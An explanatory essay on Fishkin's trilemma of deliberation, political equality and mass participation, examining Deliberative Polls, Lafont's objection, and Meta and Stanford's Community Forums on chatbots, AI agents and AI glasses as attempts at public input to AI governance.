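# Fishkin's trilemma of deliberation, political equality and mass participation, and public input to AI

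## What is the trilemma, and why would any two of the values undermine the third?

Fishkin's trilemma is a claim in democratic theory about three things people commonly want from a public decision: political equality (everyone's view counts equally), deliberation (people have weighed the arguments together), and mass participation (most of the population has taken part). The claim is that familiar institutions such as elections, referendums and public meetings can achieve any two of these, but usually only by undermining the third. The problem arises whenever a government or company consults the public on a complicated question, as companies that build chatbots have recently begun to do.

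James Fishkin, who formulated the trilemma, is a professor at Stanford University and directs its Deliberative Democracy Lab. In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive*, Moscrop (2025) calls him a leading theorist and practitioner of deliberative democracy, which aims to give ordinary citizens the time and information to reflect on public questions. Fishkin also developed the Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue.

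### The three values

Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, use "political equality" to mean equal consideration of everyone's preferences. They tie it to voting power, meaning that before anyone's preferences are known, each person should have the same chance of casting the deciding vote. Fishkin notes in *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011) that US Senate elections fail this test because a voter in Rhode Island has far more power over the Senate's membership than a voter in New York. Choosing a few hundred voters by lot from the whole population passes the test because everyone has the same chance of being chosen.

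Deliberation is the weighing of competing considerations through discussion, and Fishkin and Luskin set five conditions for it. Speakers must support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, and others must answer with opposing arguments. Participants must talk and listen with civility, and they must judge arguments on their merits, regardless of who makes them. Every view held by a significant part of the population must get attention. These conditions are purely procedural, so nobody has to accept particular premises. A real discussion can meet them to varying degrees.

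Participation is any action ordinary citizens take to influence politics, policy or the debate about them. Fishkin calls it mass participation only when most of the population takes part. A national election usually qualifies, but a universal right to sue the government does not, because hardly anyone uses it.

Each value matters to legitimacy because it answers an objection that the losing side could otherwise raise. If votes or voices have unequal weight, the losers can say that the outcome reflects the weighting. If nobody deliberated, they can say that the majority did not know what it was choosing, or that a campaign had misled it. People who had no part in a decision can object that they never agreed to live under it. Fishkin treats mass participation as a practical substitute for everyone's consent.

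### Votes open to everyone

A regulator or an AI company might ask the public whether companies should let a chatbot act as a romantic partner. The obvious procedure is a referendum, which gives every adult one vote. If turnout is high, the referendum achieves both political equality and mass participation.

Deliberation is the weak point, for a reason the economist Anthony Downs described in 1957 as rational ignorance. Studying an issue takes time, and the reward depends on the chance that one's own vote will change the result. Suppose the better policy on romantic chatbots is worth $100 to a voter, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million. An informed vote is then worth at most a hundredth of a cent to that voter ($100 × 1/1,000,000), much less than the value of an evening spent reading about loneliness, dependence and age checks. Staying uninformed is therefore sensible,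 even for someone who cares about the answer. The calculation changes for voters who count the benefit to millions of other people, and some voters study out of duty or curiosity, so the argument explains a tendency rather than everyone's behaviour.

Surveys suggest that the tendency is strong. Fishkin (2006), in *Strategies of Public Consultation*, recounts that when the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about the fictional "Public Affairs Act of 1975", large percentages gave an opinion. The *Washington Post* later told half of a sample that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act, and the other half that the Republican Congress did. The respondents had little information except who supposedly wanted the repeal.

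Fishkin and Luskin see the same trade-off in American history. The country's early institutions favoured deliberation by representatives. Primaries, the direct election of senators, initiatives and referendums then gave the public a more equal say, but moved decisions to people with less reason to study them. They concede that this picture is too stark, since legislators often posture, bargain or follow their party. Ordinary citizens have no constituents to please and can change their minds more freely, but most lack a reason to use that opportunity to deliberate.

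Some political scientists doubt that the loss matters. They argue that voters who follow simple cues, such as a trusted party's endorsement, may reach roughly the same views they would have reached by studying the issues. Fishkin and Luskin reply that people who receive balanced information and time to discuss it often change their views, which they would have little reason to do if the cues had already served them well.

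Participation can fail too, because many people may not vote even when everyone can. In December 2012 Facebook (now Meta) held a week-long vote of its users on changes to its data and governance policies. Schrage (2012), the company's vice-president for communications, reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 668,872 of more than one billion users voted, and that 589,141 of those voters (88%) wanted to keep the existing policies. The vote would have bound the company only if more than 30% of users had taken part. Turnout was about 0.07%, so Facebook treated the result as advice and adopted the changes. According to the BBC's *Few vote on Facebook data changes* (2012), these included abolishing the voting system.

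A vote in June of the same year had gone no better. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) put the count at 342,632 voters among 900 million users. Indifference is only part of the explanation. A commentary on the June vote from the Oxford Internet Institute, *your voice your vote*, called it a farce because Facebook had not properly informed its users and had set a quorum that the vote was bound to miss. Schrage maintained that the company had made substantial efforts to inform users of the December vote, with emails and notices in their news feeds. But even users who saw the notice had good reason to ignore it, because one person has almost no influence on a ballot that counts only if some 300 million people vote. The 88% majority is weak evidence of what the other billion users wanted. The two votes are therefore a poor test of how a well-run referendum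 would fare, but they show that a procedure can aim at equality and participation without substantially achieving either.

### Discussions open to everyone

Suppose the regulator instead holds public meetings on the chatbot question, with balanced briefing papers and a capable chair. In the United States, the National Issues Forums network holds similar meetings in churches and schools, where thousands of volunteers spend hours discussing a policy question with materials that set out the alternatives. Fishkin credits these forums with serious deliberation, but he objects that their conclusions do not represent the views of the whole public, because the participants chose themselves.

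People are more likely to attend a public meeting if they feel strongly about the subject or belong to an organised group. Imagine a town of 10,000 adults, of whom 300 feel strongly about romantic chatbots, perhaps because they rely on one or worry about a child who does. If half of those 300 attend, along with 1 per cent of everyone else, the meeting has 150 people with strong feelings and 97 without. Those with strong feelings are 3 per cent of the town but about 60 per cent of the meeting. Even if the chair gives every speaker equal time, the views of people who stayed home get no weight.

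Organised groups can capture an open process. When *Time* magazine invited votes for the person of the century, people in Turkey mobilised by postcard, fax and internet, and Atatürk came far ahead in every category, including greatest entertainer. In 2009, when the United States was in two wars and an economic crisis, participants in open online consultations gave the highest priority to legalising marijuana and online gambling. Both cases are good evidence that self-selection undermines representation, but neither involved much discussion, so they don't show how far a proper debate would have tempered the result.

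This part of the trilemma is less clear-cut than the argument about referendums. A meeting that attracts 247 people out of 10,000 has not achieved mass participation in Fishkin's sense, so it falls short on participation as well as equality. If nearly everyone came, most of the distortion would disappear. Suppose *t* is the share of the population that takes part, *A* is support for a ban among those who come, and *B* is support among those who stay away. The meeting then misstates the opinion of the whole population by (1 − *t*) × (*A* − *B*). With support at 60% among those present and 30% among the absent, the error is 29 percentage points at the imagined town's turnout of 2.5%, and 3 points at a turnout of 90%. The conflict with equality arises when a discussion is open to everyone but only some people come. Fishkin accepts this in the 2011 article, where he writes that getting everyone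 to deliberate, if it could be done, would combine equality and deliberation just as well as a sample does.

### A random sample

The regulator's other option is to choose the participants by lot. It draws 500 people from, say, 200 million adults, pays their expenses, and has them spend a weekend on the case for and against romantic chatbots. Every adult has the same chance of selection, one in 400,000, and a campaign group cannot fill the room with its supporters because only people who are drawn can take part. Fishkin (2019) points out in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* that precision depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly on the size of the population. If everyone drawn agrees to come, 500 people give a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, whether they are drawn from a large city or a continent.

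Selection also changes the incentive that Downs described. A participant has one vote in a few hundred instead of one in millions, and one voice in about fifteen in the small-group discussions, so reading the briefing papers becomes worth the effort. But this works because the body is small, which leaves 199,999,500 adults in the example with no part in the decision. If the sample arrives in favour of a ban and leaves opposed to one, the rest of the country has not heard the arguments that changed the participants' minds, and may well go on favouring the ban. Fishkin accepts that the result is counterfactual. It indicates what the public would think under good conditions, which the public as a whole will rarely if ever experience.

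### How strong is the claim?

Mass participation seems to have replaced non-tyranny in Fishkin's triad of values. A blog post, *Deliberative Democracy* (2011), summarises a 1991 text of his as a triangle of deliberation, political equality and non-tyranny. Non-tyranny means avoiding a policy that imposes severe deprivations on some people when an alternative would have imposed none on anyone. It concerns the effects of decisions, whereas the other values concern how people reach them.

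In *Democracy and Deliberation* (1991), Fishkin proposed that a random sample of party members meet the presidential candidates early in the primary season and vote on them. Fitts (1993), in *Book Review*, liked the proposal for that limited purpose but feared that offering meaningful participation only to a sample could worsen the decline in participation among everyone else. Participation is one of the three values in the present version of the trilemma, which is the subject of the second chapter of *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin's book on public consultation.

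Fishkin has at times come close to claiming that the three principles are incompatible. The 2011 article sorts theories of democracy by their commitment to four principles, the three in the trilemma plus non-tyranny. It identifies four useful theories, each committed to exactly two principles, and describes any that aspire to more as "utopian or vacuous". Yet Fishkin doesn't prove that the principles are incompatible, and his later position is weaker. In a reply to the philosopher Cristina Lafont, he presents the trilemma as a challenge he can solve. He says his solution is elaborate and expensive, but that the only obstacle to it, in theory or practice, is a lack of collective political will.

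The trilemma is an empirical generalisation about familiar institutions in large populations. The definitions of the three values do not rule out a society in which nearly everyone deliberates and every view counts equally. The trilemma depends on three conditions that could change: people have little incentive to learn, some are much more willing to attend than others, and large-scale discussion is costly to organise.

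Some evidence suggests that the incentive to learn is not fixed. A Deliberative Poll held before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro did not appreciably change how participants intended to vote. Fishkin and Luskin presume that the Danes were already comparatively well informed after six earlier referendums on European matters. Repeated votes on one subject may therefore teach a mass public a good deal, although knowing the facts falls short of having debated them with opponents.

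Fishkin allows an exception on a larger scale. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has argued that the American public as a whole became deeply engaged in constitutional questions during rare "constitutional moments", such as the Founding, Reconstruction after the Civil War, the New Deal and the civil rights era. If Ackerman is right, a large population can combine all three values for a time. But Fishkin cautions that no institution produced these periods by design, and that ordinary politics resumed after each of them.

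Space limited mass discussion even in ancient Athens, where the Assembly's meeting place held about 6,000 of the 30,000 to 60,000 male citizens with the right to attend. Small groups solve the space problem, but dividing 200 million adults into groups of fifteen would create more than 13 million groups, each needing a human or automated moderator. Cheaper moderation would help with staffing but wouldn't give people a reason to attend. Having one voice in fifteen would give people a reason to speak and listen once they were there, but each would still have only one vote in 200 million. Fishkin and Ackerman's own proposal for mass deliberation, a national holiday called Deliberation Day, therefore includes a payment to everyone who attends.

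## How does the Deliberative Poll respond, and does it give up participation?

Fishkin's Deliberative Poll turns selection by lot into a practical method of public consultation. The best-documented example is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains its design and the reasons for it.

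### The method

The organisers first draw a stratified random sample, selecting people at random within categories such as age or region so that each category's share of the sample roughly matches its share of the population. This protects political equality. Those selected then answer a survey before they see any materials. Their answers record their existing opinions and show whether the sample resembles the population in its views as well as its demographics.

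Participants next receive a briefing with the case for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the subject checks the briefing for accuracy and balance, because a slanted one could bias the participants' conclusions. The Dallas briefing covered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

At the event, organisers randomly assign people to small groups, which averaged 13 members in Dallas, so that most participants meet people they disagree with. A trained moderator takes each group through the competing arguments without revealing a personal view. The group then agrees on questions for experts with opposing views to answer in a plenary session. This lets participants test the briefing and fill its gaps.

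Participants finish by confidentially answering the original survey again. They never vote by show of hands or write a joint recommendation. Fishkin told The Creative Process, an interview series, that the pressure on juries to reach a verdict distorts their discussions. Confidential answers let participants disagree with their group without social consequences, and every answer counts equally.

Where possible, a control group, which had 844 people in Dallas, answers both surveys without attending. If the news changes public opinion between the two surveys, it should change the control group's opinions too, and the researchers can subtract that change from the participants' results.

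### Equal chances and small chances

For a sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* hold some opinion, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, at 4.4 points for 500 people (1.96 × √(0.25/500) = 0.044). Population size, *N*, affects the margin only through a correction factor, √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)). For the same sample, that factor is 0.9975 in a city of 100,000 and almost exactly 1 in a country of 250 million.

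A person's chance of taking part, by contrast, shrinks as the population grows, and is 1 in 500,000 in a country of 250 million. A country that size that held a Deliberative Poll every week and never picked anyone twice would need about 9,600 years to include everybody. Ancient Athens could combine selection by lot with wide participation because it had few citizens and rotated its offices. Fishkin cites the historian Mogens Herman Hansen's estimate that about one citizen in three served at least once on the Council of 500, which set the Assembly's agenda.

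Refusals weaken the claim to equality as well. *Can We Deliberate, Please?*, by the journalist James Traub, follows a later America in One Room, held online. Recruiters contacted 30,000 people, and only about 40% said they would consider taking part. Suppose that office workers accept 30% of invitations and shift workers 10%. An office worker is then three times as likely as a shift worker to take part, even though both were equally likely to be invited. Organisers can invite more shift workers to compensate, and for the Dallas event they helped people arrange leave and child care. Correcting for traits that nobody has measured, such as a taste for argument, is harder. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it reduces only the margin of error, which covers chance variation in who is drawn.

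### Pensions in Japan

Fishkin uses a 2011 poll on Japanese pensions to show how far deliberation can move opinion. One question was whether the earnings-related public pension should remain pay-as-you-go, with today's workers paying for today's pensioners, or become a funded scheme, in which workers' contributions accumulate to pay for their own retirement. *年金をどうする〜世代の選択* (2012), the project report from Keio University's Deliberative Polling centre (慶應義塾大学DP研究センター), gives results for the same 127 people at three points.

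| Preferred system | First poll | On arrival, after the briefing materials | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 69% | 63% | 35% |
| Midpoint of the scale | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| Pay-as-you-go | 11% | 16% | 32% |

Fishkin's account of this shift is inconsistent. He puts final support for the funded system at 29%, but also says that support fell by half. The Keio figure of 35% is consistent with a fall by half. Participants ended up divided almost equally between the three positions, rather than uniting behind the existing system. They were more united on tax, and support for a higher consumption tax to pay for social security rose from 64% to 75%.

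The sample is the weak part of this study. The organisers approached 3,000 people at random and 2,143 answered the first poll, but only 127 attended, and just over half of those were in their fifties or sixties. Even a random sample of 127 has a margin of error of 8.7 points. The Keio centre reports no control group, and Japan's earthquake and tsunami struck in March, between the start of polling and the forum in late May. However, 28 of the 34 points of decline came between the arrival survey and the final survey a day later. Outside events are unlikely to explain such a large change in one day, so the forum probably caused most of it.

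### America in One Room

The Dallas results are stronger evidence, because the study had a larger sample and a control group. Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had started at opposite ends of a 0-to-10 scale. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group. Each party's supporters also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

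Most of these effects faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues combined the 26 answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average fell from 4.14 to 3.87 over the weekend but was back up to 4.05 ten months later. Most of the remaining difference disappeared when participants were compared with the control group, and their warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

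The same follow-up found that in October 2020 participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8. The weekend doesn't explain the whole gap, because participants were already better educated than the control group before the event and scored 0.33 points more liberal, a bigger difference than the 0.27 points they moved in Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues estimated that the weekend's change in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 among people who had started slightly left of centre. They also found that participants followed the campaign more closely, which they interpret as a civic awakening. Some lasting effect on voting is plausible, but it is probably much smaller than the raw gap.

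Fishkin and his co-authors accept that opinions revert, but say this does not matter for a public consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is a reasonable defence of the poll as a source of advice, but it is less help to anyone who hopes that one weekend will make the public more thoughtful in the long term.

### Influence inside the groups

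Counting everyone's answers equally in the final survey doesn't guarantee that participants had equal influence in the discussion that shaped those answers. In the online group that Traub watched, about half of the dozen members spoke regularly and several stayed silent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used studies of juries to argue that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned and to give extremists more than their share of influence.

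In the Dallas groups, by contrast, people who had started at the extremes moved towards the other side on all 26 divisive proposals. Random variation would produce some of this movement, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the movement was significantly larger than in the control group on every proposal. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group.

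These findings are evidence against dominance by extremists or moderators, but they don't rule out dominance by confident or well-educated members. In Japan, younger participants at first favoured a funded pension more than older ones did, but the gap had almost vanished by the end. The Keio centre suggests that people had stopped judging the question from their own generation's position. Yet opinion had moved towards the system that older participants, who were over-represented, had been more willing to support at the start. In the American follow-up, the differences in voting intention were concentrated among people without college degrees, who may have gained most from the discussion or may have deferred to more educated members. To tell which, researchers would need to test whether groups drift towards the initial views of their more advantaged members.

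### Lafont's objection

Even a perfectly equal discussion would leave out almost everyone. Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that giving minipublics power over decisions would therefore make a political system less democratic. Their defenders claim that a minipublic mirrors the population and filters out ill-informed opinion. Lafont replies that the filtering undermines the resemblance, because a sample that resembles the public when it arrives no longer speaks for the people outside if deliberation changes its views.

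A defender could answer that the sample shows what people who did not take part would have thought if they had. Lafont points out that this holds for the majority in the aggregate, not for each citizen. People have different values, and the participants who end up in the minority have heard the same arguments as the rest. In the Japanese poll, for example, support for the funded pension fell from 69% to 35%, so at least 49% of its original supporters changed their minds ((69 − 35)/69), and more did if anyone moved the other way. A supporter who did not take part cannot tell whether they would have changed their mind too. Asking that person to accept the result anyway is asking for what Lafont calls blind deference. If defenders argue instead that the sample judges well, she replies that experts might judge better still, and that the same reasoning would count against letting the public vote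 in elections.

Fishkin answers that the deference need not be blind, because organisers can publish the reasons for a shift. In the Japanese case, he says people plainly did not want to bear the investment risk of their own retirement. But the Keio centre attributes the shift to the cost of changing systems, and several groups asked the experts about the "double burden" on workers who would pay for current pensioners while saving for themselves. Surveys measure how far opinion moved, but the reasons are open to interpretation. Lafont also replies that citizens who find published reasons convincing are trusting their own judgment, while those who remain unconvinced still have no reason to defer.

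His other reply is that a government has to decide somehow, and if it wants to follow public opinion, it can follow what people thought before studying the question or what they think afterwards. Similarly, nobody would want a jury to convict on a vote taken before the trial. This is a good reason to prefer a Deliberative Poll to an ordinary poll, which also leaves most people out. But it doesn't show that the sample should have the final say, because a government could also use the result to start a wider debate before deciding.

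Lafont favours that use. She thinks a minority could cite a Deliberative Poll as evidence that its view gains support once people hear the arguments, and press the majority to reconsider. So how much she and Fishkin disagree in practice depends on how much power the sample has. Mongolia requires a Deliberative Poll before parliament considers a constitutional amendment, but parliament still decides whether to pass the amendment or call a referendum. In 2017 South Korea's president agreed in advance to abide by a poll on two half-built nuclear reactors, and the government resumed construction after 59.5% of the sample supported it. Lafont's objection applies fully to the Korean case but only weakly to the Mongolian one.

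### Deliberation Day

Fishkin concedes that the Deliberative Poll is a second-best solution because it does not adequately provide for mass participation. He argues that Lafont's alternative, which relies on citizens' right to challenge laws in court, also falls short of mass participation as he defines it. He adds that courts sometimes weaken rights, as when the US Supreme Court struck down key provisions of the Voting Rights Act. But the two proposals do not exclude people in equivalent ways, because a dissatisfied citizen can choose to bring a lawsuit but cannot choose to be drawn by lot. And a flaw in Lafont's proposal would not justify giving binding power to a random sample of citizens.

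Fishkin's first-best solution is Deliberation Day, a paid national holiday that he and Ackerman proposed in 2004. Two weeks before a major national election, voters would watch a debate between the candidates and meet in groups of about 15 to agree on questions. They would then gather in assemblies of 500, where the candidates' local representatives would answer them. If 150 million Americans came, the country would need 300,000 assemblies. Paying them, say, $100 each would cost $15 billion, not including halls or staff. Fishkin expects that meeting online, with software instead of human moderators, would greatly reduce the cost.

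Attendance is a difficulty as well as money. Fishkin says that anyone who missed the day would be absent by choice, but he rejects that defence for open public meetings. If half the electorate stayed at home, those who came would be a self-selected group, and he accepts that their views would not show what the whole public would think. Equality would suffer less than at a public meeting, because everyone could still vote in the election two weeks later. The proposal would then achieve equal votes and a great deal of deliberation, but not everyone would deliberate. The nearest evidence on attendance is discouraging. Alice Siu, Fishkin's colleague at Stanford, told Traub that take-up was low when she tried to recruit adults for other deliberative events. But those events didn't come with a national holiday, and Traub thinks more people would volunteer if they were paid or the decision affected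 them directly.

Fishkin's recent work is still ambitious but relies less on a single day. Fishkin (2025) proposes in *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* to combine elections with deliberation to build a more deliberative society. *Review of Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2025), in the *Journal of Sortition*, describes the book as a toolbox that includes minipublics, reviews of ballot propositions, and experiments in schools and corporations. In the interview with The Creative Process, Fishkin says these methods should make elections more thoughtful rather than replace them. This largely avoids Lafont's objection, because the whole electorate keeps its vote. He also calls scaling the hardest part, but says deliberation would still help clarify what people really think even if it never reached the mass public.

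## What have Meta's Community Forums and similar polls on AI done?

Since 2022 Meta has used Deliberative Polls, which it calls Community Forums, to ask the public how its products should behave. Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) announced the first large one for that December. The forum brought together people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. It had more than 6,300 participants, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, and was far larger than any of the forums on AI that followed.

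### Chatbots, October 2023

On 28 and 29 October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the principles that should guide chatbots. They met by video in groups of about ten and considered 38 proposals. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats the event as four separate polls because the polling firm YouGov recruited each country's sample independently. The table shows the share in favour of four proposals before and after deliberation.

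| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42% to 30% | 34% to 25% | 45% to 38% | 44% to 34% |
| Chatbots should use them if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 77% to 83% | 78% to 81% | 75% to 88% | 67% to 78% |
| Informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including romantic relationships | 38% to 38% | 26% to 37% | 30% to 37% | 37% to 37% |
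| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73% to 78% | 78% to 78% | 70% to 77% | 68% to 73% |

Participants became warier of chatbots that use personal data without telling anyone, and more willing to let them use it when users have control. American opinion on romantic relationships did not change significantly (the average rating of the third proposal went from 4.40 to 4.55). Chang and colleagues argue that a lack of change deserves as much attention as the shifts, because participants kept their opinions after hearing the counterarguments.

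German support for the same proposal rose by 11.5 percentage points, but opposition stayed at about 50%. Much of the gain probably came from people forming an opinion rather than changing their minds, since the share of Germans who answered "don't know" fell from 13.3% to 4.6%.

The 1,108 people in the control group had also expressed interest in the event, so they are a better comparison than the general public. But 74% of the control group finished the study, compared with 39% of those invited to deliberate, and people who spend a weekend deliberating may differ from people who fill in a second survey. The table's figures show the change among participants without subtracting any change in the control group.

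### Agents and glasses, 2024 and 2025

The next forum, in October 2024, concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta and Stanford recruited 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) gives a control group of 1,033. They asked how far agents should personalise their help and how they should interact with users. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants wanted agents to remember past conversations, especially if users had control over this. They also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. (The same release also calls this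 the third forum, so dates are a safer guide than numbers.)

In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for an "industry-wide" forum on AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these riskier tasks if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants in both countries wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of inferring them from location or language.

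Meta held a separate forum on AI glasses the same month, with about 550 people from the same two countries. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's (2026) results for the 319 Americans, opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for recording only on the wearer's instruction rose from 72.5% to 85.5%.

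After deliberation, support for a compromise in which the glasses choose what to record but ask permission first rose from 41.3% to 46.0%. Opposition also rose, from 29.4% to 32.9%, because far fewer people answered "don't know". The average rating barely changed (5.57 before and 5.61 after). A company that quoted only the rise in support would give the false impression that deliberation had won people over.

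In all three years, the forums polled participants on whether AI has a positive impact on their lives. The share who thought so rose after deliberation in all ten national samples, with increases ranging from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. But among Americans, the share before deliberation was 49.8% in 2023 and 38.2% in 2025. Even after deliberation, the 2025 share was 47.2%, still below the 2023 group's starting level.

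Participants consistently become more favourable towards AI at events that an AI company organises, which raises the suspicion that the briefings are slanted. A control group cannot rule this out, because its members never see the briefing, and the effect of a slanted briefing would look just like learning. There is some evidence against a slant. In 2023 the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, which a promotional event would not aim for. Outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, also vetted the briefing for the industry-wide forum.

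Alice Siu of Stanford announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies. It is unclear whether that forum has taken place. Meta's list of forums, updated in June 2026, ends with November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists only the 2025 industry-wide event. Neither page would show a forum held in the autumn.

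### The forums and the three values

The forums come closest to political equality, but their recruitment falls well short of giving everyone an equal chance of selection. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, so no one else could be selected. In 2023 the firm interviewed 16,344 panel members, of whom 5,476 (34%) were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 (39%) completed the process. Chang and colleagues put participation at 9.4% of those interviewed, but this counts people assigned to the control group as having declined. A fairer estimate is that about 13% of panel members would have taken part if invited (0.34 × 0.39).

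The people who remained were not typical. About 68% of the American participants had at least some higher education, and 52% of the Germans were over 54. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race. But weighting cannot fully correct for an interest in technology, and 59.5% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. American users were 20 to 30 points more favourable than non-users to letting people use chatbots in any way they like. If only 40% of the public had used one and the gap was 25 points, the sample would overstate public support by about 5 points (0.2 × 25), which is larger than many of the changes the forum measured.

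Within the groups, Stanford's automated moderator manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who have not spoken. Meta offers equipment, an internet connection and child care to participants who need them. Participants in every country rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10. These are reasons to expect fairly equal discussions, but each participant's speaking time would be better evidence, since someone who hardly spoke could still have rated them highly.

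The quality of deliberation is also hard to judge from opinion changes, but the 2023 survey tested participants' knowledge. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States. Gains on the other four questions were smaller, though some exceeded 12 points in Germany and the United States. Even after deliberating, only 24.4% of American participants could identify the kind of data that language models learn from, up from 19.5%, although the briefing contained the answer. People can have sensible views about romance or privacy without knowing how a model works, but 38 proposals is a lot for one weekend, and many participants gave their considered judgments with a limited grasp of the technology.

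The forums have almost no mass participation. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, puts Meta AI's audience at roughly a billion people a month. The four forums on AI had about 3,485 participants in total, or one for every 287,000 of those users. Facebook's failed vote of December 2012 attracted about 190 times as many people. Meta has in effect replaced a procedure that had equal votes and little deliberation with one that has much better deliberation but hardly any participants. Unlike the forums, the 2012 vote would have bound the company if enough people had taken part, a difference the trilemma doesn't cover.

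### Who sets the agenda

Even a perfectly representative sample may answer only questions that someone else chose. Meta itself decides which topics are suitable for a forum, using the reasonable criteria that a topic be significant, pose difficult trade-offs and affect more than one product. It also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum.

Chang and colleagues group the 2023 proposals under twelve questions, such as whether chatbots should be human-like and which sources they should use. Several of the proposals would limit what Meta could offer, but none of the twelve questions is about whether a company should release a chatbot at all, how old its users should be or how it should make money from them. Participants could question experts about the proposals but could not add a proposal to the final survey.

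Wording also gives whoever interprets the survey a good deal of freedom, even when Stanford publishes every number. In Brazil, 63.7% of participants ended up agreeing that users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, yet 78.2% agreed that developers should train chatbots to avoid romantic relationships. At least 41.9% therefore supported both (63.7 + 78.2 − 100), although the two are hard to reconcile. Someone could cite the first result to argue for permitting romantic chatbots, or the second to argue for preventing them.

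Stanford's October 2025 poll instead took its proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people rather than generative AI. The 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop or use these systems.

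A legislature can impose such duties on companies that don't want them, and voters can remove the legislators. A company consulting the public about its own products can offer neither safeguard. The Colorado poll wasn't binding either, and its local sample had only 52 people, which would have a margin of error of 13.6 points even if it were perfectly random. Its advantages over the company forums were the questions it asked and the kind of body that could act on the answers.

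The forum on glasses did, however, ask who should make the rules. After deliberation, 67.9% of the Americans thought people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public, 38.9% supported a role for governments, and 23.9% wanted companies to decide. For workplaces and schools, 80.4% wanted those institutions to set the rules. Participants could therefore reject company control over how people use the glasses, but the company still decides how to design them.

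### Do the results bind anyone?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The scale is modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
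| L1 | Informs the organisation, at a time and on a question of the organisation's choosing |
| L2 | Writes a complete rule, which takes effect unless the organisation uses a predetermined procedure to amend or veto it |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under agreed conditions, such as the planned release of a model |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes |

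Meta's forums fit L1. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta's AI research lab, call the forums and similar efforts by other companies imperfect first steps that build experience. They also warn against moving up the scale too quickly, because an organisation could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were unrepresentative or poorly informed. The drop-out rates and knowledge scores from 2023 lend some support to this warning. A forum at L3 would stop Meta from ignoring the public, but it would give a few hundred people the binding power that Lafont objects to.

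Some arrangements do not fit a single level. Mongolia's Deliberative Polls on constitutional amendments begin automatically, as at L4, but parliament makes the final decision, as at L1. A company could do the same by promising a forum before every major release while remaining free to reject its advice. It would lose some control over the agenda.

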